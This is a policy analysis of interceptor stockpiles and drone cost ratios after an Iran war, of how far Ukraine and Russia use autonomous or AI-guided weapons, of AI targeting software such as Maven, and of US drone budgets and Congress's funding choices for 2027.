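The evidence mostly suggests that America used up its Patriots on ballistic missiles rather than cheap drones. CSIS found that American forces rarely fired Patriots at drones, and instead used helicopters and aircraft with guns, or air-to-air missiles. But El Cronista's *A $4 million missile to stop a $35,000 drone* reports that Gulf states fired hundreds of Patriots at drones, and cites an estimate by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America that Bahrain may have used up to 87% of its stock by late March. The National (2026) describes how Gulf defenders then moved to layered defences, with fighter jets furthest out, long-range interceptors behind them, and guns and jammers close in. They also drew on Ukraine's experience of fighting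 Shaheds.

The size of the American stock of Patriot interceptors is secret, so the figures are estimates. CSIS estimated that the United States had 2,330 before the war and used between 1,060 and 1,430 in 39 days, according to Small Wars Journal. By the end of July, after fighting had resumed, CSIS estimated that about 65% were gone, according to Army Times' *Iran war depleted US Patriot missile stockpiles, creating readiness challenges, experts say* (2026).

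The estimates for THAAD, which intercepts ballistic missiles at higher altitudes, are less consistent. TWZ's *Severity of America's Depleted Advanced Weapons Stockpiles Detailed in New Report* cites a CSIS estimate from May that 190–290 of about 400 interceptors had been used. But the July estimate of 234–278 remaining, a fall of 38%, implies that only about 150 had been used. The United States had received no new THAAD interceptors since August 2023, so CSIS must have revised its estimate downwards. In August, American officials put the number at about 200.

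President Trump said in September that the United States had more munitions than it could ever use, but the Pentagon's acquisition office, quoted by the department's inspector general, reported "strategic inventory shortfalls". The Congressional Budget Office expects certain interceptors to take at least five years to replace, which is a reason to trust the acquisition office on interceptors. Trump's claim may hold for ordinary bombs.

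Interceptors did a job that no cheaper weapon could do. Park, in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, finds no good alternative to Patriot and THAAD against ballistic missiles in the region, since Navy ships that could help are generally too far away. Only one of the 189 missiles fired at the UAE landed there, and far more would have landed without interceptors.

### A $35,000 drone against a $4 million missile

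CSIS estimates that a Shahed costs $20,000 to $50,000, with a midpoint of $35,000, and the Congressional Budget Office puts a Patriot at roughly $4 million. The cost-exchange ratio is

4,000,000 / 35,000 ≈ 114

so a defender who fires one Patriot at one Shahed spends about 114 times as much as the attacker. The range of drone prices gives anything from 80 to 200, and a second Patriot doubles the ratio. Other defences give very different answers:

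| Weapon fired at a $35,000 drone | Price | Defender's cost for each $1 the attacker spends |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot interceptor | $4 million | $114 |
| AMRAAM air-to-air missile | $1.03 million | $29 |
| Sidewinder air-to-air missile | $447,000 | $13 |
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | $3,000 | $0.09 |

The figures in the table are based on every shot hitting. Ukrainian officials claim a success rate above 60% for interceptor drones. At 60%, a successful interception costs $5,000 on average, which is still a seventh of the Shahed's price.

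Even an accurate cost ratio leaves out the value of what the drone would have destroyed. If a Shahed has a one-in-ten chance of hitting a $1.1 billion radar, the expected loss is $110 million, which easily justifies firing a $4 million missile. Even a $3,000 interceptor is wasted on a Shahed heading for an empty field.

The ratio also leaves out the attacker's drones that failed to land. At $35,000 each, the 941 drones that the UAE had detected by 4 March cost about $33 million, or $500,000 for each of the 65 that landed. That is still cheap compared with a radar, but it is 14 times the price of one drone.

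A defender's wealth also matters. Stopping 6,000 drones with one Patriot each would cost $24 billion, while the drones would cost about $210 million. The United States could pay that from a yearly defence budget of roughly $1 trillion, but Bahrain could not. The Americans would have run out of missiles long before money, because they had 2,330 and the factory makes about 600 a year, half of them for allies. For a rich defender, the number of interceptors in stock is therefore a better guide than their price. Some defenders can also bomb launchers and drone factories, which the cost ratio does not account for.

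### Why the wars differ

Control of the air best explains how much of their work crewed aircraft kept. The Iran campaign is good evidence because the same air force fought the same enemy before and after gaining control, and switched from long-range missiles to bombs once it had it. In Ukraine, neither side controls the air, and pilots on both sides have mostly had to stay at a distance. Azerbaijan is an intermediate case because its drones helped win control of the air and then made use of it.

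In the Iran war, a drone's usefulness depended on its range. CSIS judged FPV drones, which can fly roughly 20 miles, to be of no use in the American campaign. There was also no ground front in the Gulf, so the war provides no evidence for or against the finding from Ukraine about whether drones replace shells against infantry.

Enclosed waters helped the weaker side at sea. The straits at Hormuz and the entrance to the Red Sea are each less than 50 km wide at their narrowest, so ships have to pass close to shore. The Black Sea is much wider, but Russia had few ports there and could not bring in replacement warships after Turkey closed its straits in 2022. According to a Times report relayed by IRIB News, Iranian drones and missiles hit at least 15 merchant ships trying to leave through Hormuz under American protection in the second half of November. Meanwhile, the US Navy was blockading Iranian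 ports. Drones helped Iran stop other countries' trade but did not enable it to protect its own, which fits Hoover's distinction between denying a sea and controlling it.

The contrast between the UAE and Ukraine suggests that wealth made the largest difference to defence. Poorer forces could still attack, as the Houthis did when they closed much of a major trade route with a tiny fraction of their opponents' money. Because these wars differ in several ways at once, comparing them can't show exactly how much each condition mattered.

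### What may not carry over to the Pacific

The American shift to cheap bombs would be much harder to repeat against China, which has strong air defences and thousands of missiles. If American aircraft could not gain control of the air, they would have to keep using long-range missiles. They fired about 2,100 of these at Iran in 39 days. Ships that fire their Tomahawks must return to port to reload. Mark Cancian of CSIS warned in July that continued fighting at that rate would raise the risk in the Indo-Pacific to a new level (Winkie, *Iran war heats up while US weapon stocks remain depleted*).

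Distance would also rule out many cheap drones. LUCAS flies about 500 miles, enough to reach Taiwan from Okinawa but not from Guam, roughly 1,700 miles away. FPV drones would be useful mainly to soldiers defending Taiwan's beaches and cities.

The Black Sea is a closer guide to the Taiwan Strait, which is about 130 km wide at its narrowest. An invasion fleet would have to cross it on fairly predictable routes, within reach of missiles and drone boats. But China could send more ships from its own yards, which Russia could not do in the Black Sea, and could blockade Taiwan from the open ocean to the east, where ships are harder to find. China also has the world's largest drone industry, so the attacker might have more cheap weapons than the defender.

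China could probably repeat Iran's success against radars and parked aircraft, because American bases in Japan and Guam depend on the same kinds of equipment. The damage barely slowed American operations against Iran, but that is less likely to hold in a war with China. Iran's fire fell by more than 80% within a week, and Gulf partners shot down perhaps half of what it launched. China could fire far more, for longer, and the United States would start with fewer interceptors than it had in February 2026.

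## How much of the fighting is done by autonomous weapons today?

Very little of it, as far as anyone can tell. Drones cause most of the casualties in Ukraine, but people steer nearly all of those drones, by radio or through a fibre-optic cable, until they hit something. Steckler writes that the vast majority of uncrewed systems in that war are "far from autonomous". Reports about AI weapons often run together three kinds of weapon:

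| Weapon | Who or what picks the target | Who or what steers the last stretch | Public count, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | A person | A person | Russia and Ukraine each build millions of uncrewed systems a year, mostly of this kind |
| Drone with terminal guidance | A person | Software | None |
| Weapon that selects targets after launch | Software | Software | None |

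The basic Shahed-type drone fits none of the rows because it only flies to coordinates that people chose before launch. Counting all of the roughly 64,000 long-range drones that Russia launched in the first eleven months of 2026 as AI weapons would greatly exaggerate the total.

### Counting the drones

In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. Operators controlled the machines remotely, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone makers. Ukraine has no legal definition of autonomy, and its military uses "autonomous" and "unmanned" interchangeably, so an official statement about autonomous systems may describe ordinary FPV drones.

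CSIS's mid-2026 paper *Defining Autonomy* counts three to six people for each strike by a remotely piloted FPV drone, including a pilot, someone watching for jamming, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides whether to attack. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, which would be a strange use of scarce soldiers if software were flying most of its drones. The training figure doesn't show how common terminal guidance is, because drones with terminal guidance need pilots too.

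The most recent firm figure for AI-guided drones is from 2024, when Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features. It built nearly two million drones of all kinds that year, so the order equaled about 0.5% of output. The order probably didn't include guidance modules that units and manufacturers added on their own.

Only expert judgement is available for 2026. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons specialist at the University of Notre Dame, wrote in September, in an article republished by Salon, that no reliable estimates exist and that drones with AI functions are "only a small percentage" of the millions that both sides have deployed. She was counting all drones deployed so far in the war, so the AI share of those now in use may be higher.

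The 2026 CSIS paper calls automatic target recognition and navigation assistance "already routine" in Ukraine, but drones with these features could still be a small percentage of those used. If a force uses 300,000 drones a month and 5% of them have terminal guidance, its crews launch about 500 guided drones a day, which is enough to be routine for the soldiers.

### What terminal guidance replaces

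The VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian guidance system, divides the work between pilot and software. The pilot enters a PIN, which stops the Russians from using the targeting function of a captured drone, and flies towards the enemy while watching the video feed. If jamming breaks the connection, a cruise-control mode holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. The pilot then finds a target, confirms it and locks on. After that, the software flies the drone to the target, even if it is a vehicle moving at 80 km an hour.

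Much Russian jamming is local. Portable jammers protect valuable equipment within a radius of 200 to 300 metres, but recognition software can typically lock on from about a kilometre away, so the drone no longer needs its radio link by the time jamming cuts it. In November 2025, according to McAuliffe, a Ukrainian FPV drone lost contact with its operator and still struck the target the operator had selected, which was probably a Russian tank.

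The software therefore compensates for a jammed radio link, but the pilot still has to bring the drone within sight of a target and decide whether to attack it.

Autonomous guidance takes over some of the pilot's skill. Video can reach the pilot two or three seconds late, which makes a fast vehicle very hard to hit by hand. CSIS reports that soldiers learn to use autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, compared with about three months for basic FPV flying. That training probably covers little more than the guidance function, since a soldier who can lock on to a tank still has to fly the drone to it.

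A fibre-optic cable solves the same problem without AI. Jamming has no effect on it, so the pilot keeps a clear picture and full control until impact, but the drone must carry the spool and can fly only as far as the cable reaches. Steckler reports that a growing number of drones in Ukraine use one. Armies that can buy cable need guidance software less, which may be one reason the software has not spread further.

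### Does guidance make a hit cheaper?

The most quoted figures on the subject come from CSIS interviews with people from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies. They agreed that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that reach and hit their targets from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. CSIS describes this as a three- to fourfold improvement, but the ranges are consistent with anything from 3.5 times (20% to 70%) to 8 times (10% to 80%).

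Suppose an FPV drone costs $500 and a guidance module adds $300. The cost per arrival is the price of one drone divided by its chance of arriving. At the middle of each range, that gives

without guidance: 500 / 0.15 ≈ $3,300

with guidance: (500 + 300) / 0.75 ≈ $1,070

On these figures, the module cuts the cost per arrival by two thirds, and it would pay for itself if it raised the success rate from 15% to just 24%. The $300 price is a cautious assumption. The Fourth Law, whose founder Azhnyuk told Noah Smith that a drone costs about $500, sells a module for $50 to $100. The higher price allows for a better camera and installation.

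The saving depends heavily on the pilot's skill. CSIS found that very skilled pilots already succeed 30–50% of the time. Brovdi's drone units hit a target in 43% of their strike sorties in the autumn of 2026, and at that rate an unguided $500 drone costs about $1,160 per hit, hardly more than the guided one. The comparison is rough because some of his drones may already have had guidance, and some were probably bombers that drop several charges. It still suggests that guidance modules save a lot of money with average pilots and much less with the best ones, unless the module is as cheap as The Fourth Law says.

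Nobody seems to have published a trial in which the same crews flew with and without guidance against similar targets. The 70–80% figure comes from interviews, and some interviewees sell drones or guidance systems. Crews may also have saved their guided drones for large vehicles in the open, which are easier to hit.

A drone that reaches its target doesn't necessarily destroy it. CSIS says that operators expect a guided drone to strike within a "reasonable" radius, which means that it will probably hit the tank but not necessarily where the armour is thin. A pilot with a working link can steer the drone towards a weak spot during the dive, but guidance is most needed when the link is lost and the pilot can't do this. Nobody publishes real destruction rates, but if we assume that half of the manually flown arrivals destroy the target and only a quarter of the guided ones do, the cost per target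 destroyed is about $6,700 without guidance and $4,300 with it. Guidance is still cheaper, but its advantage shrinks from about threefold per arrival to about one and a half times per target destroyed.

Countermeasures will probably reduce the advantage further. Both armies put out inflatable tanks and false guns, so engineers have to keep retraining the recognition software on new footage. Russia also uses large jammers that cover far more than 300 metres, and a pilot who loses the video feed two kilometres from the target cannot lock on to it. If the success rate of guided drones fell to 30%, the cost per drone that reaches its target would be about $2,700. The CSIS interviews describe conditions in about 2024, when guided drones were rare and the Russians had little reason to prepare for them.

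### Weapons that select their own targets

Some weapons have selected their own targets for decades. Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, and the Israeli Harpy drone, which dates from the end of the Cold War, searches for radar transmitters and dives on them. Neither needs modern AI, because a missile is recognizable by its speed and a radar by its signal. The new development would be a cheap drone that uses ordinary video to tell a tank from a tractor and attacks the tank.

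Russia's V2U drone is the best-documented candidate. According to McAuliffe, Russia reportedly put it into service in early 2025. Ukrainian analysts who examined recovered V2Us found a small Nvidia computer capable of running recognition software, and the versions they recovered in late 2025 no longer had the communications equipment an operator would need. This is good evidence that nobody controls the later versions in flight, but it comes from analysts working for one side in the war, and it doesn't show how many V2Us Russia has launched, what they hit, or how often they attacked the wrong thing.

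The 2026 CSIS paper contradicts itself on whether Russia has fielded fully autonomous weapons. It says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia has come closest, with its "fully autonomous V2U", but later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Differing definitions may explain part of the contradiction. CSIS's end-to-end test requires a drone to plan its own route, navigate without satellites, find a target and choose how to attack it. A drone that flies a preset route and then selects and attacks a target would fail that test but still count as fully autonomous under the usual definition, which covers only selecting and attacking.

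The evidence on the Ukrainian side is weaker. Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukraine had struck targets in occupied Crimea with a drone that chooses targets and has no radio connection to a pilot. He gave no date for the strikes and said Ukraine was not mass-producing the drone. Reports two years ago described fully autonomous quadcopters killing Russian soldiers near Bakhmut, but other accounts said people had programmed those drones in advance, so the drones may not have chosen their own targets.

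Some attacks fall between terminal guidance and full autonomy. In July 2026 a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. McAuliffe writes that operators chose the station as the target area and the onboard software picked the exact point to strike. Whether the drone selected its own target depends on whether the target was the station or something in it.

McAuliffe thinks it plausible that hundreds to thousands of fully autonomous drones will be operating within the next few years, which implies she thinks there are fewer now. For a force that launches 300,000 drones a month, even 1,000 autonomous ones would be about 0.3% of the total. The exact share can't be determined, because an army has no reason to announce such weapons and a wreck rarely shows whether a person was in control at the end.

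The two governments' rules also differ. Ukraine's Defence Ministry requires a person to verify targets in the final stages of an attack. Russian officials also speak of "human control", but they mean that people can alter a weapon, switch it off or limit the types of target it may attack. They don't insist that someone approve each strike. Russia's position would allow a V2U without a radio. Ukraine's rule seems to forbid the drone that Fedorov described, unless officials interpret the rule loosely.

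### Why small drones can't carry the best software

An unsupervised drone has to make harder distinctions than a drone in its final dive, such as telling a working tank from a burnt-out one, a soldier from a civilian, and its own side's vehicles from the enemy's. Steckler reports that computer-vision models are fairly good at spotting familiar types of equipment, but that the kind usually fitted to drones has mostly stopped improving on the leading tests. Models that can reason about what they see might do better, but on a drone they take far too long to reach a decision in battle.

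Weight and electrical power are the main constraints. The best object-detection models that can run on small onboard computers perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions. Navigating by camera instead of satellite works badly in poor visibility, and the most reliable methods combine several sensors, which add weight and drain the battery. A quadcopter that has to lift a warhead can't carry all of this, though a large aircraft can.

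Better equipment also makes small drones more expensive, and armies use them because they are cheap. If the extra sensors and computer raised a drone's price from $500 to $3,000 and it arrived 75% of the time, each arrival would cost $4,000, compared with about $3,300 for an ordinary drone at a 15% success rate. An army might still pay that to use fewer pilots, because each FPV strike takes three to six people and labour may be scarcer than money. But it would be buying a different, more expensive weapon and could afford fewer of them.

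Steckler compares drones with the robotaxi company Waymo, whose cars carry bulky sensors and large batteries, drive only on approved roads and still need help from remote staff when they get stuck. The comparison is reasonable for recognising objects in a confusing scene but less so for safety, because an army at war may accept a failure rate that would put a taxi company out of business.

Ukrainian engineers have mostly worked around these limits by training small models on narrow sets of images, such as footage from one type of drone at one height. They find these models more accurate than a single large one. This approach suits terminal guidance, where the software only has to follow an object that a person has already identified. It is much less suitable for a drone searching alone, which may encounter things that were not in its training images.

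### Targeting software spread faster

The American military's main AI targeting tool, the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, searches images for possible targets and helps staff check them and pass them on. It does not fire weapons. Steckler cites an official of America's National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, who said that computer vision raised the number of targets processed from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000. After Maven's developers added Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, the number reached 5,000.

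These figures come from one official, and they count targets processed, not targets attacked. American forces struck 13,000 targets in Iran in the first 38 days of the war, or about 340 a day, so a system that processed 1,000 a day was already handling three times as many as were hit. The later increase to 5,000 a day can't have added many strikes, though it may have given commanders a better choice of targets. The earlier increase from 100 to 1,000 probably mattered more, because at 100 a day staff would have processed only 3,800 targets in 38 days, and commanders would have had to rely on lists drawn up before the war. Steckler judges that such systems greatly increased the speed and scale of the strikes without bringing strategic success or changing how America fights.

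Maven spread quickly partly because it made no existing weapon redundant. It took images from satellites and drones the military already had and sent targets to aircraft that were already flying, so no squadron had to give up its aircraft to make room for it. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary made it a program of record, which gives it a regular place in the budget.

Software is also much easier to update than a fleet of machines. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that recognises drones and missiles by their sound, needs about a week of recordings to learn a new type. Its engineers then update every station remotely. By contrast, the Ukrainian company ZIR takes several weeks to a month to fit its guidance kit to a new model of drone, and every drone that explodes destroys its kit. Maven also runs on large computers on the ground, so its developers don't have to worry about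 weight or battery life.

Mistakes by targeting software also matter less than mistakes by autonomous drones, at least in principle. If the software identifies a school bus as a missile launcher, an analyst can reject the suggestion before anyone fires, but nobody can correct a drone that has flown out of radio contact.

When targeting software replaces anything, it replaces staff work. The founder of Griselda, a Ukrainian system that transcribes intercepted Russian calls and extracts names and places from them, told CSIS that it cuts the labour involved by 99%. He was describing his own product, but even a much smaller saving would free many analysts.

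Connecting software to an existing force can still be difficult. Each American service is building its own command systems on top of Maven or beside it, and CSIS thinks Maven would have trouble directing thousands of drones because it was built for intelligence work. Ukraine's Delta began in 2016 as a digital map made by volunteers, and its developers connected it to modern sensors first and to older NATO systems later. Software suppliers can also object to how an army uses their products, which makers of artillery shells rarely do. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes "coercive actions" that the Pentagon took against Anthropic in February and March 2026, after the company refused to remove contract safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance.

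Speed can also weaken the human check that makes this kind of software acceptable. If 50 officers each spend ten hours a day reviewing targets, they have five hours for each target at 100 targets a day, but only six minutes at 5,000. A person still approves every strike, but that approval may mean much less after six minutes of review than after five hours.

### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, usually known as Directive 3000.09, sets the American rules on such weapons. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023. Its definition, like the usual definition of full autonomy, covers only weapons that select and attack targets themselves, so a drone with terminal guidance falls outside it if a person picked the target.

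The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is less restrictive than its reputation. Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) points out that it allows them but requires senior officials to review certain kinds, and that the deputy secretary of defence can waive most of that review in cases of urgent military need. An official statement at the time indicated that no weapon had yet needed the review, either because nobody had proposed one that was autonomous and lethal enough or because officials had granted waivers. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon has said little since about which weapons it has reviewed, so the directive does not help us count autonomous weapons.

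President Trump ordered a revision of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the text and required a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo that sets target dates for a new drone command, but the article does not mention the directive.

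Critics of the revision fear that it will loosen the rules. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, about the risks of a rapid update, asking how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if a new text shortened testing or made it harder for commanders to exercise judgement over the use of force (Gallego, 2026). His concern has some basis, since projects do not always follow even the existing guidelines. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four of the ten said that their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor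 the system continuously once it was in use. The sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

Others mainly want to change the definition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, sees a gap in the policy because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes that the term also cover software that selects targets and directs other weapons to attack them, even if it runs only on a server. Maven would not meet this definition as long as people approve each target. If the Pentagon let it send targets straight to aircraft or drones, the same software would count as an autonomous weapon.

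## What are armed forces buying, keeping and retiring?

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office that tests and buys drones. That was about 240 times the $225.9 million the group had the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). By late November Congress had not approved the increase.

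To buy a weapon, the Pentagon requests money, Congress enacts some or all of it, officials sign contracts, and factories deliver. The sum often shrinks along the way, so enacted funding is better evidence of what the military is buying than a request, and a count of delivered weapons is better than either.

### The American budget for 2027

Fiscal year 2027 began on 1 October 2026. The table gives purchases and research in billions of dollars, mostly from the Department of Defense's *FY2027 Weapons* (2026). The last column, from the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026), shows how much of each request depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain spending bills by a simple majority.

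| | 2025, spent | 2026, enacted | 2027, requested | Part that depends on reconciliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Uncrewed** | | | | |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | – | 0.23 | 54.6 | 53.6 |
| Uncrewed wingmen | 0.73 | 0.90 | 2.58 | 0 |
| MQ-9 Reaper | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0 |
| MQ-1C Gray Eagle | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Uncrewed surface vessels | 0.25 | 3.08 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| **Crewed** | | | | |
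| F-35 fighter | 13.26 | 13.23 | 21.38 | 12.31 |
| F-47 fighter | 2.34 | 3.45 | 5.04 | 0 |
| Apache helicopter | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Black Hawk helicopter | 0.95 | 1.10 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Abrams tank | 1.04 | 1.51 | 1.13 | 0 |
| Paladin howitzer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Virginia-class submarine | 13.93 | 11.82 | 15.26 | 1.44 |
| Ford-class carrier | 2.19 | 3.65 | 4.63 | 0.04 |
| Arleigh Burke destroyer | 8.41 | 7.53 | 3.59 | 0.31 |
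| New battleship | 0 | 0.13 | 1.84 | 0 |

Most of these purchases add to existing weapons rather than replace them. The Pentagon requested a total of $1.45 trillion, 44% more than Congress enacted for 2026, so it could ask for more drones, fighters, submarines and carriers at the same time. The Navy also wants a new battleship, 34 years after the last one left service.

Both crewed and uncrewed weapons lost funding. The Gray Eagle drone lost 81% of its funding, and the Apache helicopter lost 47%. Funding for drone boats fell from $3.08 billion to $0.43 billion, largely because the 2026 figure included one-time money from a reconciliation law passed in 2025. The jump from 2025 to 2026 was therefore a poor guide to the next year's funding.

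The 240-fold rise for the drone group also exaggerates the change. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request "consolidates" all uncrewed efforts, including training and maintenance, so some of the money would previously have been in other accounts. The Pentagon, now also called the Department of War, claims only that its request triples spending on drones and on defences against them. Its *Budget Overview* (2026) puts that spending at $74.2 billion, of which $20.6 billion is outside the drone group. The $74.2 billion is about 5% of the whole request, and tripling implies spending of roughly $25 billion in 2026.

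Less than a third of the group's $53.6 billion would buy drones. Military Times' *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026) lists $16.9 billion for uncrewed systems, $14.4 billion for defences against drones, $13.5 billion for moving supplies under attack, and the rest for software, staff and institutions. The article treats the $50 billion that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sought in October as separate from this request, but the two are probably the same money, since he described the $50 billion as part of the reconciliation package that already contains the group's funding. If so, adding them together would roughly double the true figure.

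### Which items Congress rescued

By the autumn the reconciliation package was in trouble. The House had passed a budget resolution with $60 billion for defence, mostly for munitions and current conflicts, instead of the $350 billion requested, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026). Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel, said Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*.

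In November Republicans on the Senate Appropriations Committee moved nearly $69 billion of the package into the regular budget. Their choices are good evidence of what Congress protects when it can't fund everything. The table compares the main items, using the committee's *Defense, 2027* and the Congressional Research Service's record of the request.

| Item | Requested through reconciliation | Moved into the regular budget | Share rescued |
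|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term munitions contracts | $43.4 billion | $40.6 billion | 93% |
| Golden Dome missile defence | $17.5 billion | $9.4 billion | 54% |
| F-35 fighter | $12.3 billion | $5.7 billion | 46% |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | $53.6 billion | $3.0 billion | 6% |

The committee gave priority to missiles and interceptors, which the war with Iran had used up. It would help pay for them by funding several ships in instalments, including a carrier overhaul and two Virginia-class submarines. The committee therefore moved money away from crewed ships, but to munitions and other priorities rather than mainly to drones.

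The low figure for drones partly reflects doubts about whether the group could spend the money well. A separate Senate Armed Services Committee bill would limit the group's funds until the Pentagon submits overdue reports. If the extra $3 billion is added to the $1 billion in the regular request, the group would still receive about 18 times its 2026 budget.

Pentagon officials had suggested different priorities. *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (Freedberg, 2026) quotes the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, on trade-offs against "exquisite weapons and systems" to pay for cheap autonomous ones. The Senate bill instead adds 25 F-35s to the 32 in the regular request. But the bill isn't law, and the House and Senate still have to agree. The House committee's version includes only the $1 billion the Pentagon requested for the group.

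A stopgap law, which keeps spending near last year's level, would be worse for drones. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes that such laws do not extend reconciliation money. The group could then have only about its old $225.9 million a year. UA.News' *US Senate subcommittee proposes $1.1 trillion for defense in 2027* reports that the current stopgap expires on 11 December. Spending is slow even after Congress approves the money. Almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 reconciliation law, officials had committed only half its defence funds to contracts.

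### Promises and deliveries

| Programme | Target | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator | Thousands of cheap systems by August 2025 | Hundreds |
| Drone Dominance | About 340,000 small drones by the end of 2027 | Army expected tens of thousands in 2026 |
| SkyFoundry | 10,000 small drones a month from the Army's own factories | Main purchasing goal falls due in 2027–28 |
| Uncrewed wingmen | About 1,000 in early plans | Two prototypes flying since 2025 |
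| LUCAS | A cheap copy of the Shahed | In combat in less than a year |

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, promised that the Replicator programme would deliver thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, mainly to offset China's advantage in numbers. Two years later the services had received only hundreds. Press reports in autumn 2025 attributed the shortfall to designs that were unreliable, expensive or slow to build. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group then "essentially absorbed" Replicator, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

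Drone Dominance is easier in one respect because its machines are much simpler. The name refers to both the $53.6 billion request and a $1 billion programme that the Army announced in December 2025. The smaller programme would supply about 340,000 drones over two years at an average price of about $2,900, roughly six times the price of a Ukrainian FPV drone. The plan was for the programme's price per drone to fall from $5,000 to $2,300 as orders grew.

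The 340,000 drones are a large quantity by American standards, but they would have lasted Brovdi's units only a little over two months at the rate those units flew strike sorties in the autumn of 2026. In October Hegseth spoke of "hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year", while the Army had expected only tens of thousands of small drones in 2026. He may have meant the fiscal year that had just begun.

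SkyFoundry is the Army's plan to make small drones in its own arsenals and depots. In 2025 officials aimed to make 10,000 a month. That November the Army secretary said the service wanted at least a million drones within two to three years. At 10,000 a month, SkyFoundry would make 360,000 in three years, so private companies would have to supply most of the million.

Weapons must still be integrated after delivery, and integration is one of the barriers Steckler expects to survive even a total war. The Army is only beginning to reorganise its units around drones. *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that it announced a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command in October 2026 and set priorities for fielding by fiscal 2028. In July it chose four companies to build prototypes that clear minefields and obstacles by remote control, a task that now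 exposes engineers to enemy fire. A first unit will be assessed in early 2027. If the machines work, they could replace people in one of the most dangerous jobs in the Army without replacing any weapon.

The Air Force designed its uncrewed wingmen, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly with crewed fighters and carry extra missiles or sensors. Its early plan for about 1,000 assumed two for each of 200 future fighters and 300 F-35s, so the number of drones depended on the number of crewed aircraft. Prototypes from General Atomics and Anduril first flew in 2025. The Pentagon's 2027 request for the wingmen is nearly three times the 2026 figure, but it is requesting more than eight times as much for the F-35, and its goal is still 2,456 F-35s. The wingmen may eventually let the Air Force manage with fewer fighters, but the request isn't based on that expectation.

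LUCAS avoided most of these problems. The Arizona company SpektreWorks designed it, the Pentagon displayed it in July 2025, and American forces in the Middle East had a squadron by December. They first used it in combat on 28 February 2026. No existing unit had to give anything up, and commanders in the region wanted the weapon. American forces fired so few that this speed is weak evidence of how fast the United States could buy LUCAS in bulk.

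### What the United States has retired

The Army has gone further than the other services in making cuts to pay for new weapons. In April 2025 Hegseth ordered it to reduce its crewed attack helicopter units, supplement them with cheap drone swarms, and stop buying the Gray Eagle. In line with that order, the 2027 request cuts combined funding for the Apache, Black Hawk and Chinook from $2.37 billion to $0.68 billion. Part of the reason, though, is a new crewed aircraft, the MV-75 tiltrotor. It is the Army's next assault aircraft, and its funding rises from $1.53 billion to $2.27 billion.

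Congress accepts only some of these cuts. Senate appropriators backed the Black Hawk and Apache reductions but added six Chinooks, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Appropriators Back Army's UH-60, AH-64 Cuts*. House appropriators would raise funding for the Black Hawk from $0.07 billion to $0.69 billion and for the Paladin howitzer from $0.10 billion to $0.67 billion. They have a good case on the Paladin, because Kuo warns about cutting proven weapons early and howitzers remain important in Ukraine.

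Retirements give a clearer test of replacement than purchases do:

| Weapon | What happened to it | What took over its work |
|---|---|---|
| Kiowa Warrior scout helicopter | Army retired it by 2017 | Apaches paired with Shadow drones |
| MQ-1B Predator drone | Air Force retired it in fiscal 2018 | MQ-9 Reaper, a larger drone |
| Older Global Hawk drones | Air Force retired them by 2022 | Other aircraft and satellites |
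| Shadow drone | Army retired it in 2024–25 | Various smaller drones |
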